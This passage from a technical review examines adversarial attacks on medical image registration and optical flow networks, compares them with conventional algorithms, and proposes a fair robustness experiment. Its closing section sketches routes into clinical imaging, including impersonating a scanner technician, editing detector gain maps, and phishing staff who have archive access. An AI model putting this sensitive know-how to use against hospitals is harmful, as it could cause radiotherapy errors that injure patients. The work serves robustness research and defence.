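The fall to 20% is more worrying if a person wouldn't notice the noise, but the abstract describes epsilon only as the noise's relative magnitude. If 0.1 is a fraction of the full brightness range, it equals about 26 of 256 grey levels, which a person would probably notice. But developers often rescale images before training by subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the range, an epsilon of 0.1 on the rescaled image is only 0.02 of the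 original range, or about five grey levels. The remark about a few per cent is more relevant to a hidden attack, but the abstract doesn't say how many image pairs it applies to.

The network could have passed on 20% of pairs even if it had stopped working altogether. Suppose the true shifts were spread evenly between −4 and +4 mm along both axes, with no rotation. A network that always returned a shift of zero would then pass whenever the true shift was shorter than 2 mm, which happens in $\pi\times 2^2/8^2\approx 20\%$ of cases. With shifts of up to 10 mm in each direction, it would pass in only 3%. The abstract gives neither the range of shifts nor the number of test pairs. But sampling error can't explain the fall, because even with 50 pairs the standard error of a 20% passing rate would be below 6 percentage points.

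There is also no control with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall at an epsilon of 0.1 came from the matched pattern and how much from degraded images. But a one-step attack can miss much worse perturbations within the same size limit, so the network could be more vulnerable than it appeared in this test.

The slower fall on photographs may be due to the larger training set, but it could also reflect differences in image content or tolerance. The tolerance was 2 mm for X-rays and 5 pixels for photographs, which are equal if an X-ray pixel is 0.4 mm wide. If the researchers had shrunk the X-rays to 1 mm pixels, the tolerance would be only 2 pixels, and a 3-pixel error would count as a failure on X-rays but not on photographs.

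The experiment shows that at least one regression network for rigid registration fails under a white-box attack. It covers one architecture and includes no comparison with a conventional algorithm and no dose calculation.

### Did the network lack high-level features?

Li and colleagues suggest that their networks "may not have learned high level features required for reliable registration". They presumably mean features such as the shape of a vertebra rather than the texture of a few neighbouring pixels. Feifei Li, the first author, returned to the idea in the 2026 review of particle therapy. There, Li and colleagues also point to the large errors that registration networks make on shifts beyond their training range, and to work by Azulay and co-workers in which moving an image by one pixel dramatically changed a network's output.

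The one-pixel result has little bearing on registration, because a registration network must respond to a shift that an object-recognition network should ignore. The errors on large shifts are more relevant, but according to the same review, conventional algorithms also become less accurate as the initial misalignment grows. Those algorithms compare brightness and learn no features, so this loss of accuracy isn't specific to networks that lack high-level features.

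A successful attack shows that the output is very sensitive to some change in the image, but it doesn't show which features the network relies on. A network could find the vertebrae correctly and still give some weight to fine texture, and an attacker would then need to alter only the texture to change the output.

It's also unclear whether registration needs high-level features. *Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration via Local Feature Representations* (2025) tested deformable networks on natural, facial and medical images with synthetic deformations, and attributes their robustness to domain shift to their reliance on local features. In the closely related *Understanding Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration*, Shao and Joshi also treat this robustness as inherent to such networks, although they write that the visual information behind the estimates "remains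 poorly understood". If the local-feature explanation is right, a network could register images from a new scanner well by matching small neighbourhoods. A pixel-by-pixel perturbation also alters small neighbourhoods, so one conjecture is that the same property might help an attacker.

"Immunity" is a generous word here, because the 2025 paper allows accuracy to vary between domains as long as a method still produces meaningful and anatomically plausible deformation fields, and a plausible field can be several millimetres wrong. That standard is compatible with the less optimistic account in *Surrogate Supervision for Robust and Generalizable Deformable Image Registration* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes deformable networks as sensitive to artefacts, mismatched fields of view and differences in modality. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that the networks are vulnerable,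 but only weak evidence of why.

### Deformable networks and landmarks

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published adversarial attack on a deformable medical registration network, such as VoxelMorph or the later, transformer-based TransMorph. It is less clear whether anyone has attacked a network for 2D/3D registration or markerless tumour tracking. The 2026 review describes attacks on a medical classifier and a segmentation network but none on a registration network, and it says that the robustness of registration networks "has not been thoroughly studied".

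The word "adversarial" appears often in this literature, but it usually describes a way of training networks rather than an attack. In most of the work that Chen and colleagues survey under that heading, developers train a registration network alongside a second network to improve registration. The second network learns to judge whether two images match, or converts one type of image into another so that they are easier to compare. Rexeisen and Jiang did study attacks in *Challenging the Robustness of Image Registration Similarity Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, but on the similarity measures used in conventional registration.

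The nearest evidence on deformable networks comes from *Assessing the Robustness of Image Registration Models Under Domain Shifts* (Kolenbrander, Prasad and colleagues, 2024). The researchers froze the weights of three networks: VoxelMorph, SynthMorph (designed to cope with different image contrasts) and a network that lets the user set the strength of the smoothness penalty. They then repeatedly adjusted the voxels of the moving image, as an attacker would, but to improve the alignment instead of worsening it. If a network needed large changes to the image before it could register it well, they took this as a sign of poor robustness.

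The researchers used 3D brain MRI scans from 51 people and registered 50 of them to the remaining one. They degraded the images with noise, blurring or a bias field, which is a gradual change in brightness across an MRI scan. They warped a separate copy of the moving image that the gradient couldn't alter, so the gradient reached the adjustable image only through the displacement field and the network. This kept the procedure from succeeding simply by editing the moving image to look like the fixed one.

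VoxelMorph was the most sensitive of the three to noise and bias fields, while all three tolerated blurring. In a test on synthetically deformed brains with a bias field, small changes to the moving image substantially changed VoxelMorph's displacement field. Some optimised images contained a faint, uneven brightness pattern that resembled a correction for the bias field.

This experiment shows that a gradient search can find small input changes with a large effect on VoxelMorph's output. It wasn't an attack, because the search started from degraded scans, improved the alignment and had no perturbation budget. Close to a given image, reversing a small change approximately reverses its effect on the deformation field, so if one direction improves the alignment, the opposite direction worsens it. An experimenter would need only to reverse the sign of the step and add a budget to turn the procedure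 into an attack. It is unknown whether equally effective directions exist for a clean scan.

Attacks on landmark detection could also disrupt registration, since two sets of matching points determine a rigid alignment. Dong and colleagues mention a targeted attack by Yao and co-workers on a network that finds several landmarks at once. Outside medicine, *Landmark Breaker* (2021) describes perturbations that protect the person in an image by disrupting facial landmark detection, so that deepfake software can't align the faces it needs.

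Such an attack could be hard to spot in a rigid registration. If an attacker moves every landmark detected in one image by 5 mm in the same direction, the best rigid fit includes the whole false shift. The residual, which is the distance left between the two sets of points after fitting, stays the same and so does not reveal the error.

### Patches in optical flow

Researchers have attacked optical flow networks far more often than registration networks. Conventional methods for both tasks search for a displacement field that minimises the mismatch between images plus a roughness penalty. The networks are often similar too. FlowNetS, an early optical flow network, is a plain encoder-decoder, much like VoxelMorph.

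In 2019, Ranjan and co-workers carried out the first attack on optical flow networks by pasting a small coloured patch into both video frames. According to Schrodi and colleagues, the patch caused errors far from where it was placed, worked when printed and put in a real scene, and had no effect on conventional flow methods. Ranjan's team suspected that the networks' encoder-decoder design made them vulnerable. If they had been right, VoxelMorph, which also has an encoder-decoder design, would be an obvious candidate for the same attack.

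Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation on KITTI 2015, a set of street scenes filmed from a moving car. They used patches 102 pixels wide, covering 2.1% of the image, and placed each where it did the most damage. The table gives the average end-point error, the distance in pixels between the predicted and true displacements. One column shows the error for patches computed against each network, and the last shows it for a patch of black and white stripes that the researchers simply drew.

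| Network | No patch | Computed patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |

FlowNetS, a plain encoder-decoder, was fairly robust to the attack, so the encoder-decoder design can't be the root cause of the vulnerability. Unlike FlowNetS, FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares features at each point in one frame with features at nearby points in the other. The researchers ran FlowNetC on attacked images but replaced this layer's output with values saved from a run with a harmless noise patch. The average error fell from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels. When they instead replaced the features that bypass the correlation layer, the error stayed high, at 28.36 pixels.

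They attribute this to the aperture problem. Through a small window, a row of identical stripes looks the same after moving by one stripe or by two, so its motion is ambiguous. FlowNetC computes the features it compares from windows of only 31 × 31 pixels, compared with 106 × 106 for RAFT and 631 × 631 for PWC-Net. Many false matches inside the patch therefore look as good as the true one, and later layers spread the resulting errors to the surrounding image.

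Schrodi and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering both networks. A version of FlowNetC with a 103-pixel window and an improved training procedure had a worst-case error of only 13.08 pixels with the striped patch. When they gave RAFT FlowNetC's narrow encoder and removed a part that supplies wider context, its error with the same patch rose from 8.69 to 19.12 pixels. These experiments make the explanation unusually well supported for this field.

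The explanation covers only patches, which the researchers say make the local problem harder rather than acting as a classical adversarial attack. VoxelMorph has no correlation layer, so FlowNetS, which was only mildly affected, is a better guide to how it would respond. Registration networks that compare many candidate displacements, as CoRe does, are more like FlowNetC. Ribs and vertebrae form repeating patterns, which could confuse such a network if its window were too small to tell one rib from another.

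### Perturbing the whole image

Perturbations spread over the whole image are closer to the attack on X-rays than patches are. Schrodi and colleagues tested them on PWC-Net, RAFT and the wider-window version of FlowNetC. Untargeted perturbations seriously damaged the output of all three, so the large window that protected against patches did not prevent this damage.

At a budget of 0.02, the targeted perturbations could steer the networks towards essentially any flow field, even one shaped like the number 42. In tests on ten randomly chosen image pairs at budgets between 0.002 and 0.02, the output moved towards the false target at every budget, and further at larger ones. Ten pairs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but enough to show that the targeted attack didn't depend on one lucky example.

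Schmalfuss and colleagues wanted a stricter test and first had to define a strong attack. Because a network may be unable to produce a given target field at all, they fix the perturbation budget and measure how far the attack gets. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the field without an attack, $\mathbf{u}'$ the field under attack, $\mathbf{u}^*$ the attacker's target and AEE the average distance between the vectors of two fields. Then

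$$\text{attack strength}=\mathrm{AEE}(\mathbf{u}',\mathbf{u}^*),\qquad \text{adversarial robustness}=\mathrm{AEE}(\mathbf{u}',\mathbf{u})$$

A smaller attack-strength value means a stronger attack, because the output is closer to the target, and a smaller robustness value means a more robust network.

In the main experiment, the attack changed the images by a root-mean-square of 0.005, or just over one grey level out of 256. RAFT originally predicted an average motion of about 32.4 pixels on the KITTI test images. When the attack aimed to make RAFT predict no motion, it reduced this average to 3.5 pixels, a drop of 89%. Reversing the motion was harder. The attack reduced the average distance between the predicted motion and the reverse of the original prediction from 64.7 pixels to 18.8.

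Their attack came closer to the no-motion target than the iterated sign method on all five networks tested and at every perturbation size. The comparison is slightly uneven because the sign method limits the change to each pixel, while theirs limits the average change. The result is still a reason to regard the 2022 X-ray result, which came from a single step of the sign method, as a lower bound on the damage possible at a given epsilon.

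An effect this large usually requires a perturbation computed for the specific image pair. When Schmalfuss and colleagues computed one universal pattern for many pairs, RAFT's average motion stayed at about 28.5 pixels. In attacks on a specific pair, using a separate pattern for each frame worked better than sharing one pattern on four of the five networks. With universal patterns, sharing was slightly better on all five. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that fitting one pattern to both frames may help it generalise.

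The two teams interpreted the results of universal attacks differently. Schrodi and colleagues found no severe loss of accuracy at small budgets and concluded that flow networks are robust if attackers can't access the image stream. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that a universal pattern computed on training images moved RAFT's output by an average of 3.52 pixels on unseen KITTI images and 8.44 pixels on Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film. The results differ partly because Schrodi's team compared the output with the true motion, while Schmalfuss's team compared it with the unattacked output. Schrodi's team also used a weaker attack, with only five steps. A shift of 3.5 pixels is small compared with 32 pixels of motion, and on its own it would be within the 5-pixel tolerance that Li and colleagues used for photographs, but it might not be acceptable in radiotherapy.

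Universal patterns transferred unevenly between networks. The pattern computed on RAFT moved the output of GMA, a similar network, by 3.95 pixels, but moved the output of SpyNet, an older and simpler design, by only 0.46. The pattern computed on SpyNet moved the outputs of all five networks by 1.9 to 2.7 pixels. An attacker who has no access to the target's weights and doesn't know its architecture might therefore do better to compute the pattern on a simple network than on the most accurate one.

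The most accurate networks, RAFT and GMA, were also the least robust, while SpyNet was the most robust and least accurate. This correlation across five networks that differ in many ways doesn't prove that accuracy causes vulnerability, but it does mean a manufacturer can't treat a good accuracy score as evidence of robustness.

### Attacks on video and moving scenes

Radiotherapy systems that track tumours process X-ray frames in sequence, so it matters whether a perturbation made for one frame also works on the next. Schrodi and colleagues cite work by Wong and co-workers on stereo networks, which estimate depth from the displacement between left and right images. Invisible perturbations badly damaged the depth estimates but didn't transfer well to the next video frame. An attacker might therefore have to compute a new perturbation for every frame.

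*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a more recent attack designed to keep up with video. It generates many adversarial examples in advance, then selects or computes the ones to display in real time. The attack takes place in the physical scene and needs no change to the victim's system. An infrared display has no direct equivalent in X-ray imaging, but preparing patterns in advance could also reduce the time a digital attack needs per frame.

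*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) cites other kinds of attack, including adversarial weather effects for motion estimation and a 2024 attack on scene flow, the estimation of 3D motion, from point clouds. Scene flow is closer than optical flow to medical registration because it is three-dimensional, but a point cloud records surfaces, while a CT scan records the whole interior of the body. *RobustSpring* (2025) is a benchmark that tests optical flow, scene flow and stereo under ordinary image corruption, such as noise, rather than searching for worst-case perturbations.

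### How far the optical flow results carry over

The attack mechanism carries over to medical images because the gradient calculation is the same as for street scenes. The size of the effect may differ, for several reasons.

One difference between optical-flow networks and VoxelMorph is the number of dimensions. Schrodi and colleagues ran their whole-image attacks on frames of 256 × 640 pixels. Two colour frames contain 983,040 brightness values and the flow field has 327,680 numbers, so the attacker controls three inputs for every output. VoxelMorph's two greyscale brain volumes contain about 13.8 million values and its 3D field has about 20.6 million numbers, or two inputs for every three outputs. An attacker therefore can't expect to produce every possible 3D field exactly. But smooth fields can be described with far fewer independent numbers, and an error in only one organ could make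 a treatment go wrong. The larger total number of inputs may also help the attacker, if the network's sensitivity to each voxel doesn't fall in proportion.

Optical flow networks learn to produce sharp jumps in motion at the edges of cars and people, which makes it more plausible that an attack could make them output the number 42. Registration developers penalise such jumps during training, so their networks probably resist sharp false fields better. However, VoxelMorph applies this penalty only during training, and a smooth false field would incur little penalty anyway.

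Anatomical motion is often much smaller than motion in traffic. The no-motion attack on RAFT could remove 29 pixels of motion because RAFT had predicted 32. If an organ had moved 4 mm, an attack that only erased the motion could cause an error of at most 4 mm. A registration network trained only on small displacements may also rarely output large ones. But an attacker needs a much smaller error, since 4 mm is already twice the tolerance in the X-ray experiment.

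Neither team fine-tuned its flow networks on KITTI before the attacks, so the street scenes were a domain shift even without a perturbation. This could make the networks seem more vulnerable than a registration network that a clinic uses on the type of scan it was developed for. Schrodi and colleagues also found that most ordinary corruptions did little harm, but that Gaussian noise and shot noise could seriously degrade the output. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons and is a normal part of X-ray imaging, so the images used to train an X-ray network already contain it.

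A perturbation that is invisible in a colour photograph may be visible in CT. On a CT scale 2,000 Hounsfield units wide, a perturbation budget of 0.02 is 40 units. Clinicians usually view soft tissue in a narrower window, perhaps 400 units wide, where 40 units is a tenth of the visible range. A perturbation of that size could show up as an odd texture on a clean planning CT, but it might be hard to distinguish from the noise in a CBCT.

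## Are conventional registration algorithms any safer?

A conventional algorithm has no trained weights to exploit, but an attacker can still calculate how its objective changes with the brightness of each pixel. The little direct evidence suggests that the similarity measures used in conventional registration tolerate small perturbations but are more vulnerable to larger ones. Nobody appears to have attacked a registration network and a conventional algorithm on the same images with equal effort, so it is unclear whether the conventional algorithm is safer, or by how much.

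### Attacks on similarity measures

Rexeisen and Jiang attacked mutual information and cross-cumulative residual entropy, two measures that can compare images of different types, such as CT and MRI. To compute mutual information, software sorts brightness values into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs at the same position in images $A$ and $B$. Then

$$\mathrm{MI}(A,B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B),\qquad H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

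Here $p(a)$ is the share of pixels in bin $a$, and the entropy $H$ measures how hard it is to guess a pixel's bin. $H(A,B)$ is the entropy of the pairs. Suppose each image is half dark and half bright. If every dark pixel in the CT lies over a bright pixel in the MRI, $H(A)$, $H(B)$, $H(A,B)$ and the mutual information are all 1 bit. If misalignment makes all four combinations equally common, the entropy of the pairs rises to 2 bits and the mutual information falls to zero.

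Cross-cumulative residual entropy replaces the share of pixels in each bin with $P(A>t)$, the share of pixels brighter than a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{E}(A)=-\int_0^1 P(A>t)\log_2 P(A>t)\,dt,\qquad \mathrm{CCRE}(A,B)=\mathcal{E}(A)-\mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathcal{E}(A\mid B)\big]$$

The measure is the average fall in $\mathcal{E}(A)$ once the brightness at the same position in $B$ is known. Unlike ordinary entropy, $\mathcal{E}$ depends on how far apart the brightness values are. An image with half its pixels at 0.50 and half at 0.51 has an entropy of 1 bit if the two values fall in different bins, the same as an image split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. But $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.005 for the faint pattern and 0.3 for the strong one, which is a reason to expect faint perturbations to have little effect on $\mathcal{E}$.

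Rexeisen and Jiang borrowed their attack techniques from deep learning. An attack of this kind uses the gradient of the similarity measure instead of the gradient of a network's loss. Plain bin counts have no useful gradient, because a slight change in brightness usually leaves a pixel in the same bin. The attacker can solve this problem by letting each pixel count partly towards neighbouring bins.

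Both measures resisted small perturbations but became more vulnerable as the perturbations grew. The researchers also saw structural patterns emerge during the attack, which may help explain why the measures eventually fail.

The half-dark, half-bright image shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose its pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the two bins meet at 0.5. A perturbation budget of 0.29 can't move any pixel into the other bin, so mutual information stays at 1 bit. A budget just above 0.3 can move any of them, so the attacker can reduce mutual information to zero. Real images have intermediate values and software uses more bins, so the change is more gradual. With 32 bins and evenly spread brightness, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move 64% of pixels into a neighbouring bin, although neighbouring bins often contain the same tissue.

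An attack causes a registration error only if it makes a wrong alignment score higher than the right one, because the algorithm returns the alignment with the highest similarity. If the right alignment scores 1.00 and the best wrong one 0.50, a perturbation that lowers the right one's score by 0.2 doesn't change the result. If the wrong one scores 0.98, lowering the right score and raising the wrong one by 0.015 each is enough to reverse their order. Rexeisen and Jiang also examined how the two measures vary across their functional landscape, which matters because a measure can be robust at one alignment and still have a competing peak nearby.

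### How far can a small perturbation move the search?

For the simplest objective, mean squared error, the effect of a small perturbation can be worked out by hand. Suppose the fixed and moving images already match and the algorithm may only shift one of them sideways. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which brightness changes along that direction at pixel $i$, per millimetre. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to each pixel of the fixed image, the best shift moves from zero to

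$$\Delta s=\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad\text{which is at most}\qquad \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The attacker reaches the maximum by brightening pixels where $g_i$ is positive and darkening those where it is negative. So a conventional search is also a linear estimator near its solution, and a matched pattern is also its worst case. Suppose 5% of an image's pixels lie on edges where brightness changes by 0.1 per millimetre, while the rest change by 0.002. A budget of 0.01 then moves the answer by 0.14 mm, or twice that if the attacker can alter both images. The same budget moved the linear estimator with 65,536 equal-sized weights by 3.28 mm.

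That estimator's weights were invented, so the two figures don't compare real systems, but they show where a difference could come from. In the search, the image itself determines each pixel's weight, $g_i/\sum g_i^2$. Pixels on sharp edges get the most weight, and a larger image with the same mix of edges and flat areas is no easier to attack. A trained network can give the right answer for real shifts and still have large extra weights whose effects cancel out on ordinary images. Removing them would do little to reduce the training error, and an attacker can choose a pattern for which the effects don't cancel.

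The advantage may disappear in deformable registration. Inside a liver with few edges, where brightness changes by only 0.002 per millimetre, the same formula gives a local error of 5 mm. The smoothness penalty would reduce this error by tying the interior to the liver's outline, and the size of the reduction would depend on the penalty's weight $\lambda$. The formula also covers only gradual shifts in the current best alignment. A larger perturbation could make a very different alignment score better, and the error would then jump.

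Like conventional registration algorithms, classical methods for MRI reconstruction (computing an image from a scanner's raw measurements) solve an optimisation problem for each input, while networks produce the image directly. A 2024 review found no conclusive evidence that learned reconstruction methods are more sensitive than classical ones to worst-case perturbations. The finding may not carry over to registration, which has a different output, and it doesn't show that the two kinds of method are equally robust. It is still a reason not to assume that conventional registration is safer.

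### Noise, domain shift and worst-case perturbations

Much of the debate about the robustness of registration networks concerns ordinary changes in the images rather than attacks. Random-noise tests measure the typical error under random changes, and domain-shift tests measure the error on images from a new source, such as another scanner. Those images may differ greatly from the training images, but nobody selected the differences to mislead the network. An adversarial test looks for the largest error that any change within the budget can cause.

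A method that withstands every perturbation within a budget also withstands random noise within that budget, because the noise is one of those perturbations. But a method that withstands random noise may still fail against an attack. In the linear example, the matched pattern moved the output 256 times as far as typical noise did.

Resistance to small worst-case perturbations also does not guarantee resistance to domain shift. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted MRI and bright on a T2-weighted one, a much larger change than a perturbation budget of 0.02 allows. Robustness can also vary between ordinary image changes. In the experiment by Kolenbrander and colleagues, VoxelMorph tolerated blurring but was sensitive to noise. For X-ray tumour tracking, the 2026 review by Li and colleagues accordingly proposes separate tests for changes in geometry, changes in image quality and adversarial perturbations.

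### The dispute over domain shift

*Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration: Magic or Mirage?* (Jena, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) compared five networks with five conventional packages on brain MRI. The study used 364 scans from the OASIS collection for training and 50 for validation, and measured Dice overlap for 35 structures below the cortex. When the networks were trained without organ outlines, the best one, TransMorph, performed about as well as the best conventional package, Greedy, and conventional packages did better in most of the other comparisons.

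Jena and colleagues argue that earlier papers made conventional software look worse than it is by changing its settings or stopping it early. The VoxelMorph paper reported a mean Dice of 0.749 for ANTs, while Jena and colleagues obtained 0.787 with the recommended settings. Part of that gap may come from the test scans, which differed between the two studies.

Adding outlines to the training loss put the networks well ahead on OASIS, where LKU-Net, for instance, reached a mean Dice of 0.904. Jena and colleagues then tested the OASIS-trained networks on four other brain scan datasets, which had different scanners and labelling rules. The conventional packages FireANTs, Greedy, ANTs and NiftyReg consistently beat the networks on all four. Networks trained with outlines no longer did better even than the same networks trained without them. The researchers advise using a network only if a large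 labelled dataset is available and the images to be registered will resemble it.

The organisers of the LUMIR competition reached a more favourable verdict in *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 21 methods on brain MRI. The training set contained 3,384 scans of healthy people, without outlines. Of the 590 test scans, 460 had outlines and 130 had landmarks placed by hand. The table shows selected results. The ranking combines Dice overlap, landmark error and the distance between outlines.

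| Method | Type | Mean Dice | Mean target registration error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honkamj | Network | 0.785 | 3.09 mm | 1 |
| MadeForLife | Network | 0.778 | 3.07 mm | 2 |
| FireANTs Greedy | Conventional | 0.752 | 3.15 mm | 12 |
| deedsBCV | Conventional | 0.696 | 3.10 mm | 19 |
| ANTs SyN | Conventional | 0.703 | 3.48 mm | 20 |
| VoxelMorph | Network | 0.714 | 3.53 mm | 21 |
| No deformation | – | 0.555 | 4.38 mm | – |

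Networks took the top ten places, but they led mostly on Dice. On the landmarks, deedsBCV's error was within 0.04 mm of the best network's, a negligible difference given that errors varied by about 1 mm between cases. VoxelMorph, the subject of much of the evidence on robustness, came last.

The organisers then tested the same methods on kinds of scan missing from the challenge's training set. These came from children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, people with Alzheimer's disease, a scanner with an unusually strong magnet, and 57 macaques. They also included T2-weighted and other types of MRI, always paired with a scan of the same type. A network came first in every task, though the conventional method FireANTs Greedy was competitive on the macaques. All methods got noticeably worse on the unfamiliar types of MRI. Accuracy on familiar scans didn't guarantee robustness, as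 the network LYU1 ranked third on the main test but often fell out of the top ten on the new data.

Jena's team and the LUMIR organisers may both be right, because they tested different situations. LUMIR had about nine times as many training scans, from more than 60 imaging centres. The organisers think this variety may have helped, but they didn't test it separately. They also prepared every new scan the same way as the training scans, by removing the skull, aligning the brain to a common template, resampling it to 1 mm voxels, standardising the brightness and cropping the image to a fixed size. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe the networks' performance as conditional on this preparation "rather than as an inherent property of the learned models".

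That qualification conflicts with the view of Shao and Joshi, of the University of Utah, that deep registration networks are inherently immune to domain shift. They trained several 2D networks on random geometric patterns and tested them on photographs, faces and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the correlation between the warped and fixed images was 0.96 or 0.97 for the networks, compared with 0.86 for SyN, the conventional algorithm in ANTs. A network that received only local features, such as edges and textures, did as well as one that received the images.

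High correlation doesn't rule out a wrong displacement field. Shao and Joshi created the deformations themselves, so they could have compared the predicted fields with the true ones, but they report only similarity and folding. The networks folded between 0.11% and 0.19% of the X-ray pixels, and SyN folded none. Shao and Joshi also retrained the networks before testing them on pairs that combined different image types, because these inputs differed too much from the original training data. The immunity they found therefore applies to new kinds of image, but not to a new relationship between the images in a pair.

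All three studies are about medical registration or something close to it, but none includes an adversarial attack. Jena's team and the LUMIR organisers aligned brain scans from different people, whereas a radiotherapy clinic usually aligns scans of one patient, often a CT with a noisier CBCT. Clinics can standardise voxel size and brightness as LUMIR did, which should help a network, but they can't easily do the same for scatter, metal implants or an organ cut off at the edge of the CBCT.

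### Movements outside the trained range

The Utah study used the same generator to deform its training and test images, so the appearance of the images changed but the range of movement didn't. It therefore doesn't test the concern of Li and colleagues that networks often fail on shifts beyond their training range, such as 15 pixels after training on up to 10. If they are right, a network could be immune to domain shift in Shao and Joshi's sense and still fail when a patient lies further from the planned position than any training example.

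Conventional algorithms have a limited range too. *CoMIR* (2020) presents a way to convert different image types into a common form before registering them. In its tests on microscope images, the success of registration by mutual information depended heavily on the size of the transformation. This is because the result depends on where the search starts. If vertebrae are 30 mm apart and the patient is 20 mm out of position along the spine, the nearest good match is the wrong vertebra, only 10 mm away, and the search may settle there.

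A conventional algorithm's limited search range is easier to work around in the clinic than a network's limited range, because staff can pre-align the images and run the algorithm again. To widen a network's range, developers have to add training examples or change its design.

Kolenbrander and colleagues applied increasingly large synthetic deformations to brain scans and registered them with a network that lets the user set the weight of the smoothness penalty. Higher weights gave poorer alignment when the deformations were large. Conventional deformable registration involves the same trade-off between smoothness and alignment, so if a study compares a network with a conventional algorithm and one has a stiffer setting, readers could mistake the effect of the settings for a difference between the two kinds of method.

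### An experiment that could settle the comparison

A fair comparison would attack a network and a conventional algorithm on the same image pairs, with the same budget, using an attack designed for each. Existing results don't meet this standard. The patch that Ranjan and co-workers computed against optical flow networks had no effect on conventional methods, but a patch computed against those methods might have worked better. The 2022 experiment on X-rays included no conventional algorithm.

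For rigid registration, researchers could start with planning CTs and CBCTs from one clinic and apply known shifts and rotations. Each movement should be within the range the network was trained on and small enough for the conventional search to succeed. The scans should come from the same scanners as the training data. Otherwise, domain shift or a large starting error could cause failures unrelated to the attack. Before the attack, both methods should register nearly all cases to within a tolerance such as 2 mm.

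The network needs projected gradient descent with many steps and several random starts, maximising target registration error. The conventional algorithm is harder to attack because its answer emerges from a search that may take hundreds of steps. If $J(\phi,x)$ is its objective for alignment $\phi$ and images $x$, the effect of each pixel on the best alignment $\hat\phi$ is

$$\frac{\partial\hat\phi}{\partial x}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\phi\,\partial x}$$

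The last factor is how strongly each pixel affects the objective's slope, and the inverse accounts for how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The same change in slope moves a shallow minimum further. The formula for a sideways shift is a special case of this one. For a rigid 3D alignment, the matrix to invert is only 6 × 6.

This gradient can only shift the existing minimum, so the researchers would need another attack that tries to create a false one. They would choose a wrong alignment, for example one vertebra too high, and search for a perturbation that makes it score better than the true alignment. They would then run the complete software on the altered images, since the registration algorithm might never reach the false minimum. Some conventional programs compare a random sample of voxels at each step. The researchers would have to average the gradient over many samples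 when attacking these programs, or the randomness would make the algorithm look more robust than it is.

At each budget, the researchers would report the passing rate and the full spread of errors for both methods, alongside the results for random noise of the same size. They should express the budget in Hounsfield units, because the network and the conventional program may rescale brightness differently. About 100 image pairs would be enough to detect a large difference. If one method passed 80% of cases and the other 60%, the standard error of the 20-point gap would be roughly 6 points, and probably less because both methods would be tested on the same pairs.

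Researchers should also test each perturbation on the method it wasn't designed to fool. If patterns that fool the network leave the conventional result unchanged, that would support using a conventional algorithm as a second check, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about it. For deformable registration, researchers would also have to match the stiffness of the two methods and measure errors both inside organs and at their edges.

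## How could such a perturbation reach a clinical image?

An attacker would have to change an image after the detector records it and before the registration network reads it. Researchers have shown that an intruder can intercept CT scans inside a working hospital, and criminals have repeatedly shut down radiotherapy departments. But no publicly known attack on a hospital appears to have used an adversarial perturbation, and there are good reasons to doubt that a criminal would bother with one.

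Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, the attacker wants any wrong diagnosis, can make only subtle changes to the image, and can neither see the network's weights nor query it. In an attack on registration, the goal would be a registration error larger than the clinic's tolerance. The threat model must also include which of the two images the attacker can reach, because the two images take different routes to the network.

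### From the detector to the treatment console

An X-ray detector is slightly more sensitive in some places than in others. Software corrects for this by dividing each raw image by a stored gain map, so anyone who edits the map multiplies every later image by a pattern of their choice. Editing the map would require access to the machine's service software, which a service engineer has and an impostor might get. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who enters a hospital by posing as a manufacturer's technician sent to run a diagnostic on the scanner.

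For CT and MRI, a computer then has to reconstruct the image from the raw measurements. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurements as

$$y = Ax + n$$

where $x$ is the image, $A$ describes how the scanner samples it, and $n$ is noise. An attacker who wants the pattern $\delta$ in the image can add $A\delta$ to the measurements, because $A(x+\delta)=Ax+A\delta$. However, many MRI scans skip some measurements to save time. Several images then fit the same data, and the reconstruction may not reproduce the attacker's pattern. Neural networks did best in reconstruction competitions in 2020 and 2024, and such a network could itself become a target. But an intruder who has got this far has little reason to touch the raw data when the finished image is available moments later.

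The scanner's workstation, typically a Windows PC, sends the finished image over the hospital network to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The image travels as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. An attacker who controls the archive server can alter every scan, while one who controls a radiologist's PC can alter only the scans opened there. The attack can start with a phishing email to an administrative assistant whose PC has access to both email and the archive. Insiders already have access to the network, and a report that Mirsky and colleagues cite attributes 56% of cyberattacks in healthcare to them.

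In radiotherapy, the planning CT goes to a planning system and then, with the finished plan, to the treatment console. It may spend days or weeks on servers, which gives an intruder time to find it. The day's CBCT, by contrast, is taken on the treatment machine and usually registered by software at the console within minutes, so an attacker would already need access to those computers.

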